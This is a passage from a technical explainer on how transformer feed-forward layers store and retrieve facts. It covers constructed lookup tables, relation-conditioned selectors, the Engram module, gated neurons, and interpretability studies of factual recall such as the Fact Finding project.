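Here $u_i$ is the vector the layer writes to select answer $i$, which need not be the answer's own vector. Suppose two answers lie on one line, at 1 and 2. Writing the first answer's own vector, 1, gives the answers scores of 1 and 2, which selects the second. Writing −1 gives them scores of −1 and −2, which selects the first. In experiments, decodability predicted how large a layer had to be to store a given number of facts ($R^2$ above 0.97), for both constructed and trained layers.

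The keys only have to be in general position, which roughly means that they satisfy no exact equations by coincidence. Sums of subjects and relations do satisfy such equations. The key for "Ana was born in" minus the key for "Ana lives in" always equals the same difference for Ben. The general guarantee therefore doesn't cover them, but a simpler construction from the same work does. Let the four coordinates of the input stand for Ana, Ben, "born in" and "lives in", with 1 for the person and −1 for the relation:

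- "Ana was born in" is $(1, 0, -1, 0)$, and "Ana lives in" is $(1, 0, 0, -1)$.
- The gate of Ana's neuron is the ReLU of the first coordinate, so the neuron is on for both questions and off for every question about Ben.
- Its other input weights are $(0, 0, -1, 1)$, which give 1 for the first question and −1 for the second.

If positive means London and negative means Paris, both answers are right. Ben's neuron has the opposite weights, $(0, 0, 1, -1)$. Each neuron stores one person's row of the table, and each additional relation adds one number to that row.

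Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, analyse an even simpler table, made of neurons that multiply two random readings of the input. With $m$ neurons, an input of $d$ numbers and $F$ facts whose keys and answers point evenly in all directions, the correct answer leads its closest rival by at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Four times as many weights therefore halve the interference. For uneven vectors, the bound includes penalties for crowded keys, for crowded answers, and for cases where the facts that a key wrongly activates are also the ones with the most confusable answers.

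| Table | Weights needed for $F$ facts | Keys | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | $F\log^{12}F$ | Random and evenly spread | Random and evenly spread |
| Dugan and colleagues | $\rho^{-2}F\log F$ | In general position | Any set with $\rho > 0$ |
| Garcia and colleagues | $F\log F$, times a penalty for uneven vectors | Any, at a cost if crowded | Any, at a cost if crowded |

Any table needs at least about $F\log F$ weights of fixed precision, because it must identify one of $F$ answers for each fact. The first row is a guarantee rather than a measurement. In tests, Nichani and colleagues' design needed between 5 and 150 times as many weights as Dugan and colleagues'. Layers trained by gradient descent needed about one-twentieth as many as Dugan and colleagues' design, so the constructions scale like trained layers but are less compact.

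### Replacing the whole table

Inside a transformer, a fact-storing layer also has to work with inexact keys, because attention mixes in some of the surrounding text. Garcia and colleagues put trained fact-storing layers into a one-layer transformer that had to find one key among irrelevant tokens. A layer that returned the right answer for every exact key could still fail at this task if the right answers scored only slightly higher than the wrong ones.

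If the layer stores the facts, replacing it should change which facts the model recalls. Garcia and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer that learned who wrote which books through a frozen table. They replaced the table with one in which 10% of the facts were different, and did no further training. The model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines successful edits, unchanged other facts and correct answers to paraphrases. AlphaEdit, the best of the editing methods they tried, scored 0.550.

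However, the set-up largely guarantees that the facts are in the feed-forward layer. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, an informal account of the earlier work, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues explain how they made their transformers rely on the table. They removed the residual connections so that information could not bypass the layer, and fixed some of the attention matrices so that attention could not store the facts. A model without these restrictions may divide the work differently.

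The title claim of *MLPs are Hebbians* might seem to settle the matter in favour of tables. A Hebbian memory is a sum of stored key-answer pairs like the matrix $W$ above, and Garcia and colleagues prove that any feed-forward layer equals such a sum. Write the layer as $B\phi(z)$, where $\phi(z)$ is its list of neuron coefficients. Take $F$ example inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i = B\phi(x_i)$, and let $\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}$. If $\hat\Sigma$ has an inverse, then

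$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_i y_i\,\phi(x_i)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z) = B\hat\Sigma\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z) = B\phi(z)$$

The equation holds whatever the layer does, even if the layer contains no facts. Being able to write the layer as a table of examples, as on the left side, is therefore no evidence that it works as one. A better test is whether the layer can handle facts that were not in its training data.

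### A selector with no facts in it

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a feed-forward layer can be enough even if it stores no facts. Their task has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and all relations draw on the same $N$ answers, so the conflict between Ana and Ben can occur. They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every question with vectors of $6R\log_2 N + 1$ numbers and a feed-forward layer with width of order $R\log N$.

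In the construction, a subject's vector consists of $R$ blocks, one for each relation, and each block contains the code of an answer. The last coordinate is empty, and attention fills it with the number of the requested relation. The feed-forward part then has to let one block through and set the others to zero. This gate does so for a single coordinate $x$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x + M(g-1)\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-x + M(g-1)\big)$$

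If $g = 1$, the terms with $M$ vanish and the result is $x$. The first ReLU passes positive values and the second passes negative ones. If $g = 0$, both ReLUs receive an input of zero or less as long as $M$ is at least $|x|$, and the result is 0. With a smaller $M$, such as $M = 2$, a blocked value of 3 would come out as 1 instead of 0.

The proof uses $2|j - \ell|$ in place of $M(1-g)$, where $j$ is the index of the requested relation and $\ell$ the index of the block. With two relations, this term is 0 for the right block and 2 for the wrong one, so it matches the gate above with $M = 2$. Since every coordinate of a code is 1 or −1, this value of $M$ is more than large enough to switch off the wrong block.

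For a small example, let London have the code $(1, 1)$ and Paris $(1, -1)$, and let "born in" be relation 1 and "lives in" relation 2. Ana's vector is $(1, 1, 1, -1, 0)$. For "Ana lives in", attention produces $(1, 1, 1, -1, 2)$, and the gates do the following:

| Block | Contents | Subtracted inside each ReLU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "born in" | $(1, 1)$, London | $2\lvert 2-1\rvert = 2$ | $(0, 0)$ |
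| 2, "lives in" | $(1, -1)$, Paris | $2\lvert 2-2\rvert = 0$ | $(1, -1)$ |

For instance, the first coordinate of block 1 becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-1-2) = 0$. The blocks sum to $(1, -1)$, the code for Paris. Ben's vector is $(1, -1, 1, 1, 0)$, and the same weights give London for "Ben lives in". The layer is a *relation-conditioned selector*, and it works for any person whose vector has this form.

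Its neurons, like conjunctive keys, require two things at once. But here they combine a relation with one coordinate of an answer's code, not with a name, so a new person needs no new neurons. A second construction by Ravfogel and colleagues makes the contrast clear, because it has one neuron for every subject-relation pair. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the two designs compare as follows:

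| | Table | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each token's vector | 22 | 1,153 |
| Neurons that look up or select | 65,536 | about 2,300 |
| Where the facts are | The layer's weights | The subjects' vectors |

The selector's layer is small because the facts are stored in the subjects' vectors. These vectors contain about 4.7 million coordinates of 1 or −1, whereas an ideal code for 65,536 facts with 4,096 possible answers would take about 786,000 bits. Ravfogel and colleagues also note that both designs have a similar total number of parameters.

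The theorem's network has one more hidden layer than an ordinary feed-forward layer, which it needs to compute $|j - \ell|$. If the vector instead had a separate on-off number for each relation, the gate would need only one hidden layer. Another version of the theorem uses $R$ attention heads as the selector instead of a feed-forward layer.

When a question chains several relations, as in "the mother of the wife of", the subject's vector must have every possible result packed into it for the selector to answer in one pass. For chains of four relations chosen from 16, that means 65,536 answers. A model that writes out each intermediate name can use that name's vector for the next step. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, models that did this were almost perfect on four-step questions with 16 relations, while accuracy fell sharply for models that had to answer in one pass.

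### What training produces

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers to see whether training would produce this solution. The models had an ordinary feed-forward layer and learned random facts about 4,096 subjects, with between 2 and 16 relations. In a control condition, the subjects' input vectors stayed at their random starting values, so the model had to store the facts in its other weights.

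With learned vectors, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall at every number of relations. With frozen vectors, 16 relations required 512. In tests with eight relations and 128 to 32,768 subjects, the dimension needed for 95% accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the vectors were learned. When they were frozen, it grew in proportion to the number of subjects if the layer's width was fixed, and roughly with the square root of that number if the width grew too. The theorem guarantees a solution with 1,153 dimensions for 16 relations, but this isn't the most compact one, since 128 were enough with learned vectors.

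Three tests examined how the trained models work:

1. **Readout.** For each relation, the team fitted a linear map from a subject's vector to its answer and tried it on other subjects. In models with enough dimensions, the maps were almost perfect for learned vectors. For frozen vectors they were at chance.
2. **Swapping one answer.** They used these maps to make the smallest change to a subject's representation that should replace one answer. In models with enough capacity, the output usually changed for that relation and stayed the same for the others. The reported scores use the best of several versions of each change, so a typical change may work less well.
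3. **New facts.** They froze the trained model, drew entirely new random facts and calculated subject vectors from which the old maps would read the new answers. Without retraining, the frozen layer answered many of the new questions correctly. The same procedure gave results near chance for models trained with frozen vectors.

The third test is the strongest evidence for a selector. A table would have no entries for the new facts, so its answers should be no better than chance. The test also reverses Garcia and colleagues' experiment, in which the rest of the model stayed the same and a new layer brought new facts. Both kinds of model can learn to recall facts perfectly, so good recall alone doesn't show which design a model uses.

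### Errors when space runs out

With too few dimensions, the answers in a subject's vector overlap and the selector can no longer separate them. The model should then often give the right person's answer to the wrong question, such as Ana's residence instead of her birthplace. Ravfogel and colleagues classified the errors of models that were too small for 16 relations:

| Subject vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that answer another question about the same subject |
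|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

If errors were random, only 0.37% of them would be other answers for the same subject. At 48 dimensions, the model assigned an average probability of 36% to the correct answer and 34% in total to the same subject's other answers. When the model was wrong, the correct answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

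The frozen models also made this error far more often than chance. The error can be expected from a table, because the entry for "Ana, lives in" partly matches a question about her birthplace. So one such error is weak evidence for a selector, and the difference between models of similar accuracy is more informative.

Nichani and colleagues describe the opposite mistake in a simplified attention model learning facts that involve many more subjects than relations. Partway through training, the model ignored the subject and answered from the relation alone, so a question about the capital of France would produce a random capital. This mistake reflects a stage of learning rather than a lack of space, but it shows that the relation can dominate an answer as easily as the subject can.

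### Probes of pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for packed answers in five real language models (two Qwen models, two Llama models and Phi-4) with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the output direction of an answer's first token from the subject's vector. The data covered 42 relations for people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and they tested the probes on subjects that were not in the training data.

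The team scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the correct token ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. Averaged over the models, the score at the best layer was 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films. For people, the score was already 0.44 in the initial token vectors. The best layer was usually in the second half of the network.

The language model Claude had compiled these facts, so the team repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata facts, testing each model only on facts it could recall. In three of the models, the probes ranked the correct token first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. For facts about which languages a person speaks, the figure was about 85%.

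The probe results are correlational, unlike the causal evidence from the toy models. They show that many answers are linearly readable from the subject's vector, but a probe can find information that the model never uses. This study did not test whether changing a pretrained model's vectors would change its answers. Hernandez and colleagues did so for some relations by editing GPT-J's vectors, and their results support packing.

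The evidence from pretrained models for a feed-forward selector is weaker still. Such a selector should favour the sport in a person's vector, but Chughtai and colleagues measured direct effects and found that feed-forward layers at the final position raised many sports about equally.

The two designs may also work in sequence. In the toy models, each subject is one token, and training can store all its answers directly in that token's vector. When a name spans several tokens, the early feed-forward layers that enrich its vector could act as the table, and later layers could select from it.

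### Engram: a fixed lookup with a gate

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built a separate lookup into a language model and let the context control its strength. Their module, Engram, works in four steps:

1. It takes the last two and the last three tokens and converts each group into row numbers in large tables. The same tokens always lead to the same rows.
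2. It joins the rows into one vector $e$ and computes a key $k = W_K e$ and a value $v = W_V e$.
3. It compares the key with the current residual-stream vector $h$, which already contains information from earlier text.
4. It multiplies the value by the resulting gate $\alpha$ and, after some light mixing with nearby positions, adds it to the residual stream.

The gate is

$$\alpha = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(k)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

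The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. RMSNorm rescales a vector to length $\sqrt d$. Ignoring learned scale factors, the gate therefore equals $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\sqrt d\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $k$. The main model has $d = 2560$, so a cosine of 0.1 gives a gate value of 0.99, a cosine of −0.1 gives 0.006, and perpendicular vectors give 0.5. A small change in context can therefore switch a retrieved value on or off.

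However, the gate can't select one fact from that value, because it multiplies the whole of $v$ by one number. If $v$ contained both "Warsaw" and "physicist", the gate would strengthen or weaken them together. The model has four parallel residual streams, each with its own gate, but all four receive the same $v$. The lookup also covers at most three tokens, so at the end of "Marie Curie was born in", it retrieves an entry for "was born in", and the name has to come through attention.

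Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model containing Engram with one of the same size that had additional feed-forward units instead. Engram raised the score on the trivia test TriviaQA from 48.8 to 50.7, but on PopQA, another test of factual knowledge, only from 19.2 to 19.4. The gain on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, was larger, from 50.9 to 55.9. The researchers suggest that the lookup relieves early layers of recognising common phrases, which leaves more of the network for other tasks.

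The model came to depend on Engram for facts. With the module's output switched off, it kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on C3, a reading test in which the passage supplies the answer. Part of the loss could come from giving later layers inputs unlike those in training. The test also can't show whether Engram stores the answers or supplies a representation of the name that later layers need to find them.

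Removing the gate from a smaller model was one of the three changes that increased prediction error the most. A single Engram module worked best in the second layer, after one round of attention had added some context. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues show, which use the most interpretable of eight gates per token, the gate opens at the end of familiar phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "Princess of Wales". Later layers would still have to choose between Alexander's birthplace and his teacher.

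## What one neuron can contribute in different contexts

Engram's gate can strengthen or weaken a retrieved value but can't pick one fact out of it. Every neuron in an ordinary feed-forward layer has the same limitation. Neuron $i$ adds

$$m_i(x)\,v_i$$

to the residual stream. Context can change the size of the coefficient $m_i$, and sometimes its sign, but it can't turn the neuron value $v_i$ towards a different answer.

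If we ignore normalisation, the neuron's direct effect on the score of token $t$ is $m_i(x)\,c_t$, where $m_i(x)$ is the neuron's coefficient and $c_t$ is a fixed number for that token. If the neuron raises the score of "Warsaw" twice as much as that of "physicist" in one text, it does so in every text where its coefficient is positive. A negative coefficient reverses the order. A neuron on its own can therefore rank at most two tokens first, one when its coefficient is positive and one when it is negative.

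### When a neuron changes sign

A ReLU neuron never has a negative coefficient, but a gated neuron can. Its coefficient is $\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)(u\cdot x)$, so the sign depends on two readings of the input:

| Gate reading $g \cdot x$ | Input reading $u \cdot x$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Adds $v$ |
| Positive | Negative | Subtracts $v$ |
| Negative | Positive | Subtracts $v$, usually weakly |
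| Negative | Negative | Adds $v$, usually weakly |

The last two effects are usually weak because SiLU never falls below about −0.28.

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) recorded how often each combination occurs for every neuron of OLMo-7B on 20 million tokens. One neuron in the last layer has an output direction corresponding to "again", and both of its readings are positive when the residual stream points away from "again". In 67.7% of cases, the gate reading was positive and the input reading negative, so the neuron subtracted "again". In the strongest examples, the next word was usually a different adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In another 17.3%, both readings were negative and the neuron added "again". The strongest of these examples often came at words like "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation. The other two combinations showed no obvious pattern.

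This neuron has opposite effects on the same word in different contexts. A sign change is more useful for selective recall when the two ends of the direction correspond to competing answers, as London and Paris did in the gated neuron example with Ana and Ben.

Negative coefficients can be common. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that a neuron in Gemma 3 4B had mostly positive gate readings, while its input readings were positive and negative equally often.

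*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared what neurons read with what they write in 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote in a direction similar to one they read. In more than 80% of these, the output direction was close to the input weights $u$, while the gate responded to something else. When the gate is open, such a neuron strengthens a concept that is already present, or its opposite if that is present instead.

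These neurons were most common in the early-middle layers, while neurons in the last layers tended to remove the directions they read. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the amplifying neurons help add related facts to a subject's vector, since their outputs are similar to their inputs but not identical. For example, a neuron might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin". They based this on the weights alone and had not yet tested it by switching the neurons off.

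### Three neurons and two answers

A fixed direction can still contribute to different answers if other neurons cancel part of it. Let $a$ be the direction that raises "Warsaw" and $b$ the direction that raises "physicist", and take three neurons with the values

$$v_1 = a + b, \qquad v_2 = a - b, \qquad v_3 = b - a$$

Suppose neuron 1 fires for Marie Curie, neuron 2 for questions about birthplaces and neuron 3 for questions about professions, all with strength 1.

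| Active neurons | Sum of their values | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a + b$ | Tie |
| 1 and 2 | $2a$ | Warsaw |
| 1 and 3 | $2b$ | physicist |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $a + b$ | Tie |

Neuron 1 writes the same vector in every row. It supports "Warsaw" in the second row and "physicist" in the third because of the other neurons that fire with it. Since $v_3 = -v_2$, one gated neuron whose activation changes sign could replace neurons 2 and 3.

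Neuron 2 doesn't need to contain any information about Curie, because it can raise the scores of all cities and lower those of all professions, much like the additive votes for answers of the requested type. But neurons 2 and 3 need information about the question in their input, so if the question comes after the name, they have to act at a later token.

The scheme stops working if the wrong neurons fire. Neuron 3 might respond to something else in the text, because many neurons fire in unrelated contexts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), for example, splits the gate weights of one Gemma-2 neuron into parts that respond to expressions of time, negation and programming terms. If neuron 3 fires with strength $\varepsilon$ during a birthplace question, the sum becomes

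$$(2-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, b$$

"Warsaw" still wins as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than 1.

In a full layer, many active neurons interfere at once, but silent neurons add no interference, even if there are thousands of them. As with attributes packed into one vector, random overlaps add up slowly. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, $k$ unrelated neurons of strength 1 disturb the score of any one answer by about $\sqrt{k/1024}$. With 20 active neurons, the disturbance is 0.14, small compared with a correct contribution of 1.

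The disturbance can be much larger in real layers. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that up to half of a layer's 4,096 neurons are active at a time, and the same estimate then gives a disturbance of up to 1.4, enough to obscure many answers. Most active neurons are probably much weaker than the few that matter. The activations of the Gemma 3 neuron in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* are consistent with this, with a sharp peak at zero and a few very large values.

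*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures harmful interference directly, in a one-layer transformer that has to fit 4,096 possible tokens into a residual stream of 256 numbers. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, but other contributions usually outweigh it. When the model had to complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", the feed-forward layer scored "ATION" highest, attention scored "ely" highest, and the direct path from the current token scored "Mrs" highest. "E" was the only token that all three scored fairly highly. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats.

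### Could the amount carry the meaning?

Context controls the size of a neuron's contribution, so different sizes could in principle represent different things. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) report such a pattern in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. Their "neurons" are individual numbers in the hidden-state vector near the end of the model, not feed-forward neurons, so the results apply to feed-forward layers only by analogy.

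They gave models texts from several categories, such as sports and business news, and recorded each number's values for each category. The values formed roughly bell-shaped distributions. Among the numbers that responded most strongly, the distributions for different categories had different centres and often overlapped little. For each category, the team defined a range around the mean $\mu$,

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

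where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. They then tried to make the model fail on one category without affecting the others. One method set the selected numbers to zero on every text, and the other did so only when a number fell within the target category's range. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Whole neuron: target | Whole neuron: others | Range only: target | Range only: others |
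|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

The range method damaged the target about as much as removing whole neurons did, and it damaged everything else less. It also harmed general language modelling less. With the news categories, it raised Llama's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 7.0 to 8.0, while removing whole neurons raised it to 12.8.

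Part of this advantage arises because the range method zeroes the same numbers less often. In Llama, the large losses on other categories suggest that the ranges overlap substantially. A bell curve may also describe some feed-forward neurons poorly. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) identifies a group whose inputs depart from that shape, mostly on the negative side.

The bigger gap is that these masking experiments don't test whether any later part of the model reads the ranges. A linear readout can't, because it turns twice the amount into twice the effect. A later feed-forward layer could, for instance by combining three neurons:

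$$\mathrm{ReLU}(m-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(m-3)$$

This expression is 1 when $m = 2$ and falls to zero at 1 and 3, so it detects only medium amounts. Whether trained models do this is an open question.

Some evidence suggests that a neuron's effect isn't simply proportional to its activation. In experiments described in *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), pushing a single neuron by a calibrated amount switched a model's answers from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts. Another such push made a model multiply 3 and 4 instead of adding them, as long as the push stayed within a certain range. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an informal and highly experimental account, describes a neuron that favours names over generic words only in a narrow band of activation, and only by 0.1 to 0.15 logits. Both papers describe a neuron with one effect that appears at certain strengths, rather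 than a neuron that stores two concepts at different strengths.

### Shared words can look like shared storage

An explanation of how a neuron holds several concepts first needs evidence that it does. A neuron that fires for "bank" in texts about loans and in texts about rivers might encode two concepts, or it might only detect the word "bank".

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated these possibilities with 407 ambiguous English words. They compared the feed-forward activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more when sentences shared a word with different meanings than when they shared a meaning expressed by different words. The team expressed the difference as a ratio,

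$$R = \frac{\text{overlap}(\text{same word only}) - \text{overlap}(\text{same meaning only})}{\text{overlap}(\text{both}) - \text{overlap}(\text{neither})}$$

A positive value means the word contributes more than the meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

Some of this is unsurprising, because two occurrences of "bank" start from the same token vector, and GPT-2's token vectors alone already give a ratio of 0.71. The team also measured activations at the ambiguous word itself, where the causal mask blocks any later clue. But the mask can't be the whole explanation, because BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, showed the same ordering.

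The result weakens one common argument for superposition but does not refute superposition. Among neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the input pairs that activated them shared a word. That figure applies only to ambiguous words, though, and when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score, they reclassified only about 10% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, which they consider a lower bound.

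A neuron that fires for "Marie Curie" in a text about Warsaw and in a text about radium may be responding to the name, so its activity in both texts isn't evidence that it stores her connections to both Warsaw and radium.

A few neurons did distinguish meanings, though they made up less than 1% of each layer in most of the models. When the team replaced the activations of neurons tuned to a word's second meaning with their averages, GPT-2's perplexity rose by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on sentences with the first. Doing the same to neurons tuned to the first meaning caused a smaller rise (0.55), again confined to sentences with that meaning. Context can therefore change which neurons matter for the same word, although most neurons respond similarly to both meanings.

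### An attempt to decode facts across many neurons

Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* project (2023) is the main attempt to explain, neuron by neuron, how a trained language model looks up facts. The team focused on the narrow problem of how Pythia-2.8b identifies whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

They first removed everything the model didn't need for athletes with two-token names. The reduced model added one vector for the first name and one for the surname, passed the sum through five feed-forward layers, and used a linear readout to identify the sport. It was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of names.

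A linear layer couldn't do this, for the same reason that a linear memory fails on Ana and Ben. If it links both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan to basketball, it must also link "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan" to basketball. So at some point the layers have to detect combinations of names.

The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect a full name and write all the facts about that person at once. It failed three tests:

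- The five layers should then work independently, but blocking the connections between them clearly reduced performance.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan and replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact said almost nothing about its effect on another. The only exception was a moderate correlation between the years of his NBA draft and his Olympic appearance.
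- The neurons that act on the readout should detect the combination themselves. The team measured how much more a neuron responds to a full name than its parts would predict:

$$E = m(\text{Michael Jordan}) - m(\text{Michael}\,\cdot) - m(\cdot\,\text{Jordan}) + m(\cdot\,\cdot)$$

Here a dot stands for other names. $E$ is zero for a linear response and positive for a neuron that needs both names. For these neurons, typically only about 23% of $E$ arose in the neuron itself, and earlier layers produced the rest.

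The second test is the most relevant to how one name can lead to several answers. It suggests that different neurons supply different facts at the same token, so the facts about a person are not all stored in a single neuron's value. However, the test covers only one athlete, and other neurons may compensate when one is missing, which could hide neurons that contribute to several facts.

Under the second hypothesis, early layers would scramble each name into a vector nearly perpendicular to all the others, and later layers would look up that vector. The feed-forward layers did remove much of the additive structure, mostly 60% to 70% of it. But pure scrambling should prevent linear classifiers from identifying the sport until the lookup begins. Instead, their accuracy increased gradually throughout the layers. The layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. The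 team rejected the strict version of the hypothesis and considered a looser version almost impossible to test.

The one meaningful neuron found fired more for baseball players and boosted "baseball". Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Some of its effect came from amplifying what earlier layers had computed. In other texts, the same neuron fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping".

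Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup and stopped after about six or seven months of full-time work. They think they failed because memorised facts offer little structure to find. For example, nothing about the name "Tim Duncan" implies basketball. They recommended treating the early layers as a black box that turns a name into a vector of facts, and studying how later layers use that vector. One of them later called the results "fairly negative" and suggested other approaches, such as transcoders.

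### Recognising names with six neurons, or two

A much smaller problem can be solved by hand, which makes it possible to compare the solution with what training finds. Suppose a network has to distinguish the names of eight athletes from mixtures such as "Peyton Ruth". Give each athlete a three-digit binary code and create two neurons for each digit, one for the athletes with a 0 and one for those with a 1. Each of the six neurons then covers four athletes and computes

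$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{first} + \text{last} - 1)$$

where "first" is 1 if the first name belongs to one of its four athletes and 0 otherwise, and "last" does the same for the surname. A real name activates three neurons, one for each digit. A mixture activates at most two, because the codes of two different athletes differ in at least one digit. The network accepts a name if more than 2.5 neurons' worth of votes come in. The method needs only 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

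Two of the neurons that fire for "Peyton Manning" also fire for "Peyton Ruth". Whether the model recognises the name depends on whether a third neuron fires with them, so no single neuron is enough to identify a person in this example.

Another solution uses two neurons. It assigns 1 to "Babe" and −1 to "Ruth", 2 to "Peyton" and −2 to "Manning", and so on. The sum $s$ of a name's two numbers is 0 for every real name, but 1 for "Peyton Ruth". The neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$ both output 0 for every real name, and one of them fires for any mixture. Two neurons are enough for any number of athletes, as long as no first name or surname appears twice.

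A six-neuron network that researchers trained on the task used both methods. A couple of its neurons voted for real names, and others formed pairs whose output counted against mixtures. Only the voting method would help with recall, because its pattern of active neurons identifies the athlete, and later layers could use that pattern to look up a sport. The two-neuron method gives the same output, zero, for every athlete.

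A problem with eight names and a yes-or-no answer is much simpler than Pythia's lookup. But if training mixes methods on a problem this small, it may well do so in a language model too. That would help explain why tests of single, simple hypotheses on Pythia gave such messy results.

### Are sparse features a better unit?

Sparse autoencoder features seem to describe what a model recalls better than neurons do, but the advantage is smaller and less certain than the most favourable comparison suggests. That comparison comes from *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which studied factual recall in two Gemma-2 models.

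They removed the features or neurons that were most active for a fact and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Removing features of the residual stream after the feed-forward layer cut the probability by about 85%, compared with about 45% for neurons. Removing a single feature cut it by about 60%, compared with about 20% for a single neuron. Features were also easier to describe. A language model's predictions of their activations had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real values, four times the figure for neurons.

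The first comparison isn't quite fair, because the residual stream also contains everything that earlier layers have written. Features of the neuron activations themselves are a closer match, and removing those cut the probability by roughly 77%. Even this figure may be too high, because Chen and colleagues removed each feature by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, and reconstruction errors could account for some of the drop.

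The team also used both features and neurons to erase invented private facts, such as social security numbers, that they had trained the model to recall. The feature-based method succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the neuron-based method. On rephrased questions, the rates were 70% and 25%. The feature-based edits preserved about 70% of unrelated answers, and the neuron-based edits only 20%. But the feature-based method changed selected individual weights, while the neuron-based method deleted a neuron's entire output, so the difference in collateral damage may be due as much to the size of the edit as to the choice of unit.

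Features have some of the same faults as neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word did not distinguish its meanings, and an autoencoder with four times as many features did hardly any better. One GPT-2 feature, labelled as responding to "intensifying adjectives and adverbs", responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Ye and colleagues found that neurons and features detect concepts almost equally well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

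Neurons have an advantage over features for explaining how a layer computes its output, because neurons are the model's own parts. Features are also limited to a fixed direction, so a feature for "Marie Curie" can't point to Warsaw in one sentence and to physics in the next without help from other features or later layers.

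## How attention decides which neurons fire

Context can switch a neuron on or off, but it can't change which answer the neuron's value promotes. At the final token of "Marie Curie was born in", any information about the name or the relation that makes a neuron fire must have arrived through attention.

The effect of an attention head on a neuron is a dot product. Leaving out normalisation and constant offsets, the input to neuron $i$ splits into

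$$k_i\cdot x = k_i\cdot e + \sum_h k_i\cdot a_h + \sum_l k_i\cdot F_l$$

where $e$ is the starting vector of the current token, $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $F_l$ is the output of an earlier feed-forward layer at the same position. A head pushes the neuron towards firing if its output points roughly along the neuron key, and away from firing if it points the opposite way.

Suppose a ReLU neuron receives a total input of −2 from everything except two attention heads. If each head adds 3 when it detects the context it responds to, either head can make the neuron fire, so several contexts lead to one output. If each adds only 1.5, the neuron fires only when both heads are active. One head could then supply the subject and the other the relation, making the neuron's key conjunctive. Selective recall needs neurons that require both heads, but the best-documented examples are neurons that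 either head can activate.

### Several contexts for one word

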